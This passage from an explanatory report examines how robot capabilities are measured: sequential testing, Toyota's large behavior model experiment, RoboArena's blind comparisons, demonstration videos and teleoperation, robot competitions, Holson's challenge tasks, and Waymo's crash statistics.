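Snyder and colleagues report that their method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size. It also needed up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure, because partial credit carries more information. But partial credit measures average progress, so the pancake policy could score higher than a rival while serving fewer pancakes. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because the test is more likely to stop during a lucky run. A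 sequential test is therefore an efficient way to choose between two policies, but forecasters usually need to know how often a policy will succeed, and the test estimates that only roughly.

### The Toyota Research Institute's experiment

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) reports one of the most careful experiments so far. "Large behavior model" is the institute's name for a robot foundation model. The experiment tested whether a policy pretrained on many tasks performs better than one trained only on the task in question.

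The team pretrained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 545 hours, covering 532 tasks, were its own, and the rest came from public collections. It then compared three kinds of policy: a pretrained model with no further training, a pretrained model trained further on one task (fine-tuning), and a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. The physical tests used two robot arms at a table. Three tasks were short and came from the pretraining data, such as putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of the table. Five were long tasks absent from that data. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from a jar, unsheathe it, slice the apple, wipe the knife, sheathe it again and put it back.

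Each policy had 50 physical trials per task in each set of conditions, and normally 200 in simulation. The team analysed 1,800 physical trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. For every physical starting arrangement, a tester ran all the competing policies in random order without knowing which was which. The testers answered questions about each stage, and other people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recordings, including some from earlier rounds. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases. That much disagreement hardly matters when policies succeed about half the time, but it would be a serious problem if the same method were used to show that a robot succeeds 99% of the time.

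In some tests, the team deliberately changed the conditions. On the physical robots, it used unfamiliar objects and clutter, or moved the task to a workstation missing from the fine-tuning data. In simulation, it mostly changed the lighting, colours, textures and camera positions. This table gives the number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned model was better than the policy trained from scratch by a statistically significant margin in success rate:

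| Tasks | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, in pretraining data | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Physical, new and long | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| Simulated, in pretraining data | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Simulated, new and short | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated, new and long | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In most of the remaining comparisons, the team could not tell which of the two performed better. The advantage was clearer when the team counted partial progress, with the fine-tuned model ahead on four of the five long physical tasks. When the team combined the tasks, fine-tuned models needed three to five times less task-specific data to match policies trained from scratch. For example, the policy trained from scratch never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, and a pretrained model did better on that task with only 15% of the demonstrations.

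Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was never significantly better than a policy trained from scratch in eight comparisons on physical robots, and in three it was worse. The team suspects that its models' small language components made them poor at following instructions, and says that early work with larger models looks promising. Fine-tuning didn't always help. When told to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of trials, and in 89 out of 200 the robot never left its starting position.

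These results support the view that broad training makes new tasks easier to teach. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable robots are, because the Toyota team chose tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, where differences are easiest to see. The team warns that easier arrangements or more demonstrations would raise the success rates. A forecaster who compared these rates with another laboratory's would mostly be comparing the difficulty of the two laboratories' tests.

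The statistics describe only the particular models that were trained. Training the same model twice can produce policies of different quality, but the team judged this variation too expensive to measure. After the trials, the team also found that a programming error had put some of the pretraining data on the wrong scale. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error had done little harm under normal conditions and some harm under changed ones, but the team didn't repeat the physical trials.

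Even with 50 trials per policy, an ordinary statistical test comparing policies that succeed about half the time has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 27 percentage points or more. The team concludes that many robotics papers, with smaller samples and similar effects, may be measuring statistical noise. This is a fair reason to doubt reports of progress, but it applies equally to small studies that find no improvement.

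### RoboArena's blind comparisons

The Toyota team controlled its conditions tightly, so its results come from a small number of tasks at similar tables. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a network that lets evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, as long as they compare two policies under the same conditions. The network began at seven academic institutions, which all used the same type of robot arm on a movable table.

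An evaluator asks a central server for a test, and the server picks two policies at random. The policies run on remote computers, and the evaluator receives only their network addresses, not their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, runs one policy, restores the scene and runs the other. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. The preference can reveal differences that don't show up in the scores, because evaluators often gave two policies the same score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently.

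The simplest way to turn these preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability *θ* and assumes that

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*_A − *θ*_B)).

Equal abilities give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. A program finds the abilities that best fit all the recorded preferences. The model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but on RoboArena one evaluator may choose a task that both policies complete easily and another may choose one that neither can start. Atreya and colleagues therefore added a version that sorts the comparisons into hidden groups of tasks. It gives each group a difficulty and adjusts for policies that are unusually good or bad at that group's tasks.

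The original experiment compared seven policies in 612 pairs of trials. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task after each pair, for a total of 4,284 trials, and the organisers treated the order of the average scores as the true ranking. The ranking from the pairs matched the true one better than a conventional test with 17 standard tasks and 44 trials per policy did, and about 100 pairs were enough for a good match. The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena because the pairs and the full scores came from the same scenes, while the conventional test used different ones. The simulated ranking in *MESA* (2026) broadly agrees with RoboArena's.

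*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) later found that RoboArena's rankings were more precise than the data justified. It extended sequential testing from two policies to many. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and a test that allows a 5% chance of error on every pair is likely to get at least one wrong. AnyRank sets a single limit, usually 10%, on the chance of any mistake in the whole ranking. It divides this allowed error among the pairs and, whenever it decides a pair, redistributes that pair's share to those still undecided. With four RoboArena policies, this method determined the complete order in about half as many trials as one that gave each pair a fixed share.

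AnyRank could not separate the top five of the original seven policies using about 5,100 trials. It could establish only that all five were better than the sixth, π0, and that π0 was better than the seventh. RoboArena's methods nevertheless produced a complete order from the same data, and that order changed as more data arrived. In a smaller test with four policies, the method used for the public leaderboard ranked PG-Diff above π0-FAST, while AnyRank ranked them the other way with 90% confidence. Badithela and colleagues call the leaderboard's order incorrect. That goes a little too far, because AnyRank compared average progress while the leaderboard uses preferences, and the two may legitimately differ. The changes in RoboArena's order as more data arrived are harder to justify.

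For forecasting, the average scores matter more than the ranking. The best of the seven policies made 46% of the possible progress on tasks that evaluators chose, and π0 made 35%. These policies date from 2025, but they were among the first that anyone could run in a new room without further training. Their scores are well below the success rates that developers report on tasks they choose themselves.

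The leaderboard has since grown and become harder to interpret. An undated blog post by a robotics researcher, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, found DreamZero near the top, along with Spirit, a policy from a Chinese start-up. Spirit was competing for first place, but the site had marked it as having too few trials for much confidence. When Badithela and colleagues ranked 15 RoboArena policies using all the available data, many were statistically indistinguishable.

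Blinding hasn't fully protected the ranking either. In June 2026 Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers, announced that they had found evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures. *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026) explains that some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often failed to complete their assigned comparisons. This could bias a ranking if a team abandoned comparisons that were going badly for its own policy. Blinding might not prevent this, since teams host their own policies and could see when their server was in use. Neither source reports that anyone cheated in this way.

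### Transfer to new objects, rooms and tasks

A general-purpose robot would have to work in places its developers have never seen, so tests of transfer provide the most relevant laboratory evidence for predictions about it. The basic method is to set something aside before training and use it only in the test.

New objects are the easiest to arrange. The Toyota team bought at least five new versions of each important object and checked, as well as it could, that none had appeared in the pretraining data. A new room is more demanding because the lighting, furniture and camera views all change together. New tasks are the hardest to define. After several years of recording, the team struggled to think of physical tasks that differed meaningfully from those it already had, which is partly why it chose such long ones.

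A task described as "unseen" may still have been demonstrated to the robot before the test. The Toyota team's new tasks were missing from the pretraining data, but both kinds of policy received demonstrations of them. The team didn't test the pretrained model without demonstrations, because it didn't expect the model to succeed. The experiment therefore measured how much teaching a robot needs to learn a new task, not whether it can do one that nobody has taught it.

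Training data can leak into a test in several ways. Someone may record demonstrations in the test room, or adjust the policy after watching it fail there. Physical Intelligence's robot probably benefited from something similar when it turned a key without looking at the keyhole. Leakage is harder to rule out when developers combine public datasets from dozens of laboratories, because nobody has a full list of the objects and rooms in them. Some of RoboArena's test rooms may also resemble the training rooms, since several of its organisers helped to create DROID, the dataset on which its policies trained. Policies also usually contain an image-recognition network trained on pictures from the internet, which can make an object familiar to the network even if the robot has never handled it.

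Like leakage, the choice of test conditions can make transfer look easier than it is. Before its main experiment, the Toyota team informally tried many kinds of change and chose some that were easy to arrange, avoiding those that made the robot fail from most starting positions. This was sensible, because a test can't distinguish between two policies that always fail. But as a result, the published results cover only moderate changes.

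In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a policy called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The company had trained the policy on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the internet. The test jobs included putting dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer. The company also used mock rooms to compare versions of the policy trained on different numbers of homes with a version trained on those same rooms. The version trained on about 100 homes did nearly as well as the one trained on the mock rooms.

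This comparison shows whether a robot does badly everywhere because it lacks skill, or only in new rooms because its skill doesn't transfer. By that measure, unfamiliar rooms were no longer much of an obstacle for π0.5 on these jobs, but the jobs themselves were still difficult for it. The company gave credit for partial progress, so its scores don't show how often the robot finished a room. The result also applies only to a few kinds of tidying, in rooms and on tasks that the developer selected.

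The company next asked whether a robot could recombine skills it had learned separately. In 2026 it reported that a later policy, π0.7, could use an air fryer when a person coached it through the task. If the robot had never practised the whole sequence, this is more interesting than recognising a new mug, because it suggests that developers won't need to record every chore. But the person who breaks the job into steps does part of the work, much as a remote assistant does. A fair test would record how many instructions the person gave, how the robot did without them, and whether anyone had improved the wording after earlier failures. It would also count every recording of an air fryer in the training data, since even a few could help.

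### Who chooses the tasks

Sceptics object that published results show robots at their best because developers choose the tasks, the objects and when to stop adjusting the robot. A company that tries 30 chores and publishes results for only the 10 that work may give a false impression of what its robot can do in general, even if it reports each success rate honestly.

Blind testing only partly answers this. It stops testers from favouring a policy, but in the Toyota team's blind tests the institute still chose the tasks. Independent testing is a better answer and is now more common. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes public rankings for simulated and physical robots, with 30 policies in the simulated ranking and three expert human operators for comparison. In August 2026 the best policy completed 14.9% of trials on the 42 simulated tasks, and π0.5 completed 6.9%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026).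 These scores show how much a policy's apparent ability depends on who sets the test. They don't contradict the results from unseen homes, because the tasks are different and a simulator may make a policy look worse than it is.

Independent physical tests remain scarce because they are expensive. The robotics researcher who wrote about leaderboards helped run a competition at Meta in which robots had to find an object in a home and carry it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered in simulation, but the organisers tried only three entries on a real robot, and only briefly. Tests run by the companies themselves are cheaper, but they raise the original objection again. In the same blog post, the researcher notes that a new NVIDIA policy leads a simulation leaderboard run by NVIDIA's own staff. This does not surprise him, but he still considers in-house evaluation the hardest kind for outsiders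 to manipulate.

RoboArena is the strongest reply to the sceptics because its evaluators have no obvious reason to choose tasks that flatter one developer. However, it mainly tests a single arm picking up objects and moving them around a table. Its results are also hard to compare over time, because evaluators can choose harder tasks as policies improve. Atreya and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it does keep the ranking informative. But average progress could stay at 46% for years while robots became much more capable, or rise because evaluators had switched to easier tasks. The Bradley-Terry abilities don't solve this problem, since they only measure policies relative to each other. To measure improvement over several years, someone would have to keep a fixed set of tasks, hide it from developers and run old and new policies on it side by side.

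Viola Schiaffonati, a philosopher of science at the Polytechnic University of Milan, distinguishes controlled experiments, which test a hypothesis while holding other factors fixed, from what she calls explorative experiments. In an explorative experiment, engineers put a new machine into a realistic environment to find out what it can do, because they have no theory that predicts how the two will interact. They can't control every factor at the start because they don't yet know which factors matter. On this view, a robot's first attempt at a task in a stranger's kitchen can count as an explorative experiment rather than a badly designed controlled one. It can show that something is possible or reveal a failure that nobody had thought of. But engineers can't use it to estimate a success rate, because they are still changing the robot and the task in response to what they see.

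## Demonstration videos, competitions and challenge tasks

Outsiders usually see a video of a robot succeeding at a task, and rarely see its earlier attempts. If the video is genuine, it proves that the robot did the task once. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Steve Newman (2026) points out that hardly anyone can try a general-purpose robot the way they can try ChatGPT, so people have to judge progress from such videos, which he considers a poor way to do it.

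### What a video leaves out

The most important omission from demonstration videos is the number of attempts. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A robot that works half the time has an 88% chance of producing a video of a success within three attempts. One that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance within 100 attempts, and viewers couldn't tell the two videos apart.

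Cuts can hide even more failures when the task is long. Suppose a task has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each step half the time. If it must start again after every mistake, it will need about 1,000 runs on average to finish. If the company films each step separately and joins the clips, the robot will need only about 20 attempts at single steps.

Companies also speed up their videos, so a four-minute job seems to take one minute. They can choose an easy starting arrangement, which mattered greatly in the T-shirt-folding tests described earlier. Viewers also can't tell from a video how many hours the robot practiced with the same shirt on the same table.

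### Who was controlling the robot

A live demonstration can't be edited or sped up, but the robots can still be teleoperated. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests at an event for the company's Cybercab. Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video". That was true, but people were apparently controlling the robots remotely, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The event was evidence that Tesla's hardware could serve drinks when a person supplied the perception and decisions, but not that Tesla's software could supply them.

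The Norwegian-American company 1X disclosed more when it launched its home robot, NEO, in October 2025. During a Wall Street Journal test, a voice explained that an operator in another room was controlling the robot. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the launch video labelled two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. 1X also tells customers that they can schedule one of its staff to guide the robot through chores it doesn't know. The company therefore didn't hide the teleoperation, but a casual viewer could easily have missed it because the video labelled only the autonomous scenes. 1X's chief executive hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026, but the two labelled scenes were weak evidence that the company would do so.

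Token Runner, a little-known website, also tried to check ten videos from six robot makers in October 2026. By its count, three were labelled as showing autonomy, all from Figure, one was partly labelled, five had no label, and one couldn't be checked. This is one site's reading of a few videos, so it can't establish how common unlabelled videos are. The labels are also only the companies' own claims.

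A long uncut video gives viewers more evidence. In June 2025 Figure, an American maker of humanoids, published an hour of video of one of its robots turning packages on a conveyor so that a scanner could read their labels. The company claimed that the robot oriented about 95% of packages correctly and took about four seconds over each. At those rates, the robot would handle roughly 900 packages in an hour and make about 45 mistakes, which viewers could count. If the mistakes were independent, that many trials would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about one and a half percentage points.

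Figure could still have chosen its best hour, but this would matter less than choosing the best of 100 short clips, since every hour contains hundreds of attempts. The larger limitation is that all the packages passed along the same conveyor, so the video is good evidence of how the robot performs at that workstation but very weak evidence of how it would perform in a kitchen. The video's length also cannot rule out a hidden operator, so viewers must trust the company or send an inspector to check.

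### Failures in public

In a competition, the organisers set the tasks and the time limit, and spectators can count how many robots start and how many finish. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held its final in California in June 2015. Each of 23 teams had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks inspired by the Fukushima nuclear accident, such as driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Three teams completed all eight, and the winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took under 45 minutes. Many other robots fell over, which edited videos could have left out to make most of them look ready for disaster work.

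These robots were only partly autonomous. People operated them remotely, and DARPA deliberately degraded the connection so that the robots had to do some things on their own. The challenge therefore tested how well a person and a robot could work together over a poor connection.

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing are much larger. They grew from 280 teams in 2025 to 666 in 2026, when 2,056 robots took part in 51 events, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper and promotes the Games heavily, but the newspaper's reports include many failures. In a firefighting event held at a real fire station, robots had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, close valves and put out a fire. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that only three of the 12 teams that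 competed on one Sunday finished. A company's own film of the event would probably have shown one of those three. Rain and changing light confused some of the robots.

A result such as three in 12 describes the entrants as a group. Each robot gets only a run or two, far too few to estimate its own success rate. Competitions also reduce selection but don't eliminate it, because teams choose which events to enter and can practise for the published tasks.

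Competition results don't always show whether a robot was autonomous, either. At the 2025 Games, most medal winners used a remote control, according to the trade publication All About Industries, although an autonomous robot won the 100 metres. The rules were stricter in 2026. SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt* cites a figure from Huawei, a partner of the Games, that over 40% of events required full autonomy. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a requirement covering nearly all the sports, but doesn't make clear whether the 100-metre sprint was an exception.

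In the household event, robots tidied a living room, folded clothes and did laundry for up to 300 points. If a person intervened, the whole run counted as remote control and earned half the points, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). A teleoperated robot with a perfect run would score 150 and beat an autonomous one that earned 140. This is a reasonable way to reward autonomy, but readers can't tell from the final ranking alone which robots worked without help.

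Liu Weiliang, a Beijing official, told Xinhua that performance at the Games was itself evidence of commercial viability. Performance there is some evidence that a robot can do the task outside a laboratory, but a hotel manager would also want to know what the robot costs, how often it fails in a month and who has to intervene when it does.

### Why running says little about handling objects

The robots' best time for the 100 metres fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds in the final on 26 August 2026, after a run of 8.86 seconds earlier that week. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this a significant milestone because balance, impacts and motor performance all become harder to manage at speed. He says the more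 meaningful questions are whether a robot can stop safely, notice obstacles and recover from mistakes. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that most of the sprinters on the opening day ran into a padded wall after the finish, and that one caught fire.

Sprinting and dancing are physically demanding but require little understanding of the surroundings. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A flat floor pushes back in much the same way at every step, so engineers can predict fairly well what a movement will do. Objects are less predictable, because a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when a robot picks them up, and the robot has to adjust its grip as they bend, slip or spill.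 Unitree's humanoids did backflips and martial arts on Chinese television in February 2026 without teleoperation, but they were performing a routine and did not have to work out how to handle unfamiliar objects.

Robots at the Games did less well in events that required more than running fast. In the 4 × 100 metres relay, where large robots had to pass a baton on a narrow track, only one team finished and reached the final. It won in 4 minutes 11 seconds, about seven times as long as four legs would take at the record sprint pace. A Tiangong team, using the same family of robots as the sprint champion, completed only one of the three firefighting tasks. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) likewise contrasts the sprint records with robots' difficulty with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

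Brooks, quoted by Scientific American, says that when people see a robot do one thing well, they mistakenly assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. A robot that can sprint may have no program for carrying a tray, which a human sprinter could easily do. Some sceptics also overstate their case. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, thinks it is easier to send people to the Moon than to build a humanoid that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher. He gives good reasons why the dishwasher is hard, such as slipping plates and clutter, but the Games don't provide enough evidence for such a sweeping comparison.

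### A test published in advance

Benjie Holson, a roboticist at OpenAI who previously worked at Google X, was disappointed by the first Games because he thought people wanted robots to do chores. His *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025) set 15 tasks, which he filmed himself doing. He designed them to expose the weaknesses he saw in robots that learn from human demonstrations: no sense of touch or of force at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Robots can fold towels and T-shirts despite these weaknesses, so he thought that success at folding had led people to overestimate robots.

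To win a medal, a company had to submit an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. These rules exclude most of the usual tricks, although they don't require the company to say how many attempts it made. Holson told Scientific American that he expected robots to complete some of the bronze tasks within a month or two and the most difficult ones in a year to 18 months. He thought hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away.

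By January 2026 companies had completed 12 of the 15 tasks:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
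| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: unclaimed |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence announced its ten successes together in December, about three and a half months after Holson set the challenge. He called the speed "wild". Some journalists credit the company with 11 because its robot also peeled an orange, but the robot used a tool, which the rules forbid, and the company didn't count that attempt. The robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into its hand. He has since listed a stricter one-handed version of that task as unclaimed.

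Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots had an average success rate of 52% and made 72% of the possible progress. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The company had fine-tuned its robot foundation model on each task separately, using under nine hours of recordings for most of them. The recordings for the sock task contained 176 successful examples. A similar model without the robot pretraining completed none of the tasks and made 9% of the possible progress.

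Enthusiasts can fairly conclude that robots were more capable than a well-informed roboticist had thought. Physical Intelligence didn't choose the tasks, and its robots averaged a 52% success rate when a medal required only one success on video. Cameras provided enough sensing even for the key and the peanut butter. The result also shows that a company with a good foundation model can teach a robot a difficult new task with roughly a day's worth of recordings. It is weaker evidence about chores nobody has recorded, because those depend on the kind of transfer that laboratories test with unseen rooms and objects.

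A robot that fails about half the time is no use as a housekeeper. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make these policies fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data. But the results don't show that the 52% success rate is near the limit, and Physical Intelligence says it did not do everything it could to raise it. The unclaimed tasks also aren't all harder than the completed ones, since the company's robot opened the self-closing pull door, which Holson ranked as harder than the unclaimed push door.

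After these results, Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. It was reasonable to shorten it, since his old estimate assumed that even a useful demonstration in a home was far off. The size of the cut is a matter of judgement, because the demonstrations don't measure how long it takes to make a product reliable. Holson gives the example of Waymo, which had cars driving on roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

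Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* in January 2026. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, making a bed, putting on a duvet cover, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. He still requires an uncut video but dropped the ban on speeding it up, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to comply. As of early September 2026, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the tasks.

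This is evidence against the idea that robots will now meet every challenge within three months. It doesn't prove that no robot can do any of the tasks, since companies may not have tried them or may not have bothered to enter. For example, robots made beds in the hotel event at the 2026 Games, but nobody appears to have submitted a run that met Holson's conditions, which include two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. Holson also says he is less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

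### What to ask about a demonstration

Newman suggests checking a robot video against a list of technical challenges to see which ones the scene might avoid. His list includes dexterity, making sense of a cluttered scene, replanning after a surprise and knowing the context, such as where a household keeps its supplies. Figure's package video tests the first two to some extent but hardly tests the others, because the robot never has to plan far beyond the next package or know anything about who will receive it.

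The cases above suggest some further questions, and each has at least one good precedent:

| Question | Example of an informative answer |
|---|---|
| How many attempts were there, and how many succeeded? | Physical Intelligence published an average success rate along with its videos |
| Did anyone control or help the robot? | In a test in 30 unfamiliar homes, Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety |
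| Is the video uncut and at normal speed? | Holson's first set of rules required both |
| Who chose the task, and when? | Holson published his tasks before companies began training for them |
| How much practice did the robot have with this task, and with these objects? | Physical Intelligence used 176 examples to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out |
| What happens after a mistake? | One firefighting team allowed its robot three tries with the extinguisher |

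Figure said in September 2026 that its success rate in those 30 homes was 56%, according to Token Runner. That rate is far more useful to a forecaster than a flawless video because it includes the failures.

A company's video of a robot making a hotel bed shows, on its own, that the robot made one bed. If the company also reports that the robot made 18 of 20 beds without help, each in a different room that wasn't in its training data, a forecaster can start to make a rough estimate of how well it would do in similar rooms.

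## The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have one of the largest public records of any autonomous machine. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's online safety hub, while a robot in a competition gets only a run or two. The robotaxis drove among people who had not agreed to take part in a test, and US regulators require operators to report even minor crashes. Most of the public record comes from Waymo, however. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, collected the federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS) and found that Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024.

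### How many miles would prove safety

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, written at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If each mile counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence:

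*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release, because answering some questions about injuries and deaths would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving.

Waymo has now driven the required distance by carrying passengers. It drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace its total passed 275 million in July. But this doesn't prove that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles,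 and two would raise it to about 580 million. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. Lastly, the formula assumes that the same driver drove every mile, but Waymo has changed its software many times.

The distance needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. If they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive over 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. If they caused 80% fewer, 580 million miles would probably be enough. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

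### Waymo's crash comparisons

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they already allow a useful comparison. Waymo's hub compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
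| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo publishes its confidence intervals only as charts, so the intervals in the table come from the number of crashes that its percentages imply. They are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human rate. The interval for serious injuries is the widest of the four because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

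Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the about 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because good software can stop a car from hitting the vehicle in front but can do much less about the driver behind.

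The latest peer-reviewed comparison, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The current figures, which cover nearly five times as many miles, are 96% for intersections, 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so the earlier results were not due to chance.

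These comparisons depend on how Waymo's researchers estimated the human crash rate. They took human crashes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They weighted each area by how much Waymo drives there, because some places are much more dangerous than others. They estimated that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

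The researchers also count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

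Underreporting is harder to correct for. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, while US officials estimate that police don't record about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers. The researchers therefore divide the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. They don't correct the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

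### Objections and independent studies

Waymo produces these figures itself and has an interest in the result. The company replies that its crash data come from mandatory federal reports, that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and that journals have reviewed the method. But peer reviewers don't usually redo the analysis, so an independent study is better evidence.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a study, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which were serious enough that a human driver would normally have told the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of these serious crashes involved Waymo cars without a driver, in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed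 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, a reduction of 68% (interval roughly 60% to 76%). *Rise of the machines* also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. This fits the pattern in Waymo's own data.

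Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless crashes is much harder to sort through than data on crashes by human drivers. That is true, and the result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. But even if they had missed a fifth of the crashes that belonged in the count, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 60% below the human rate.

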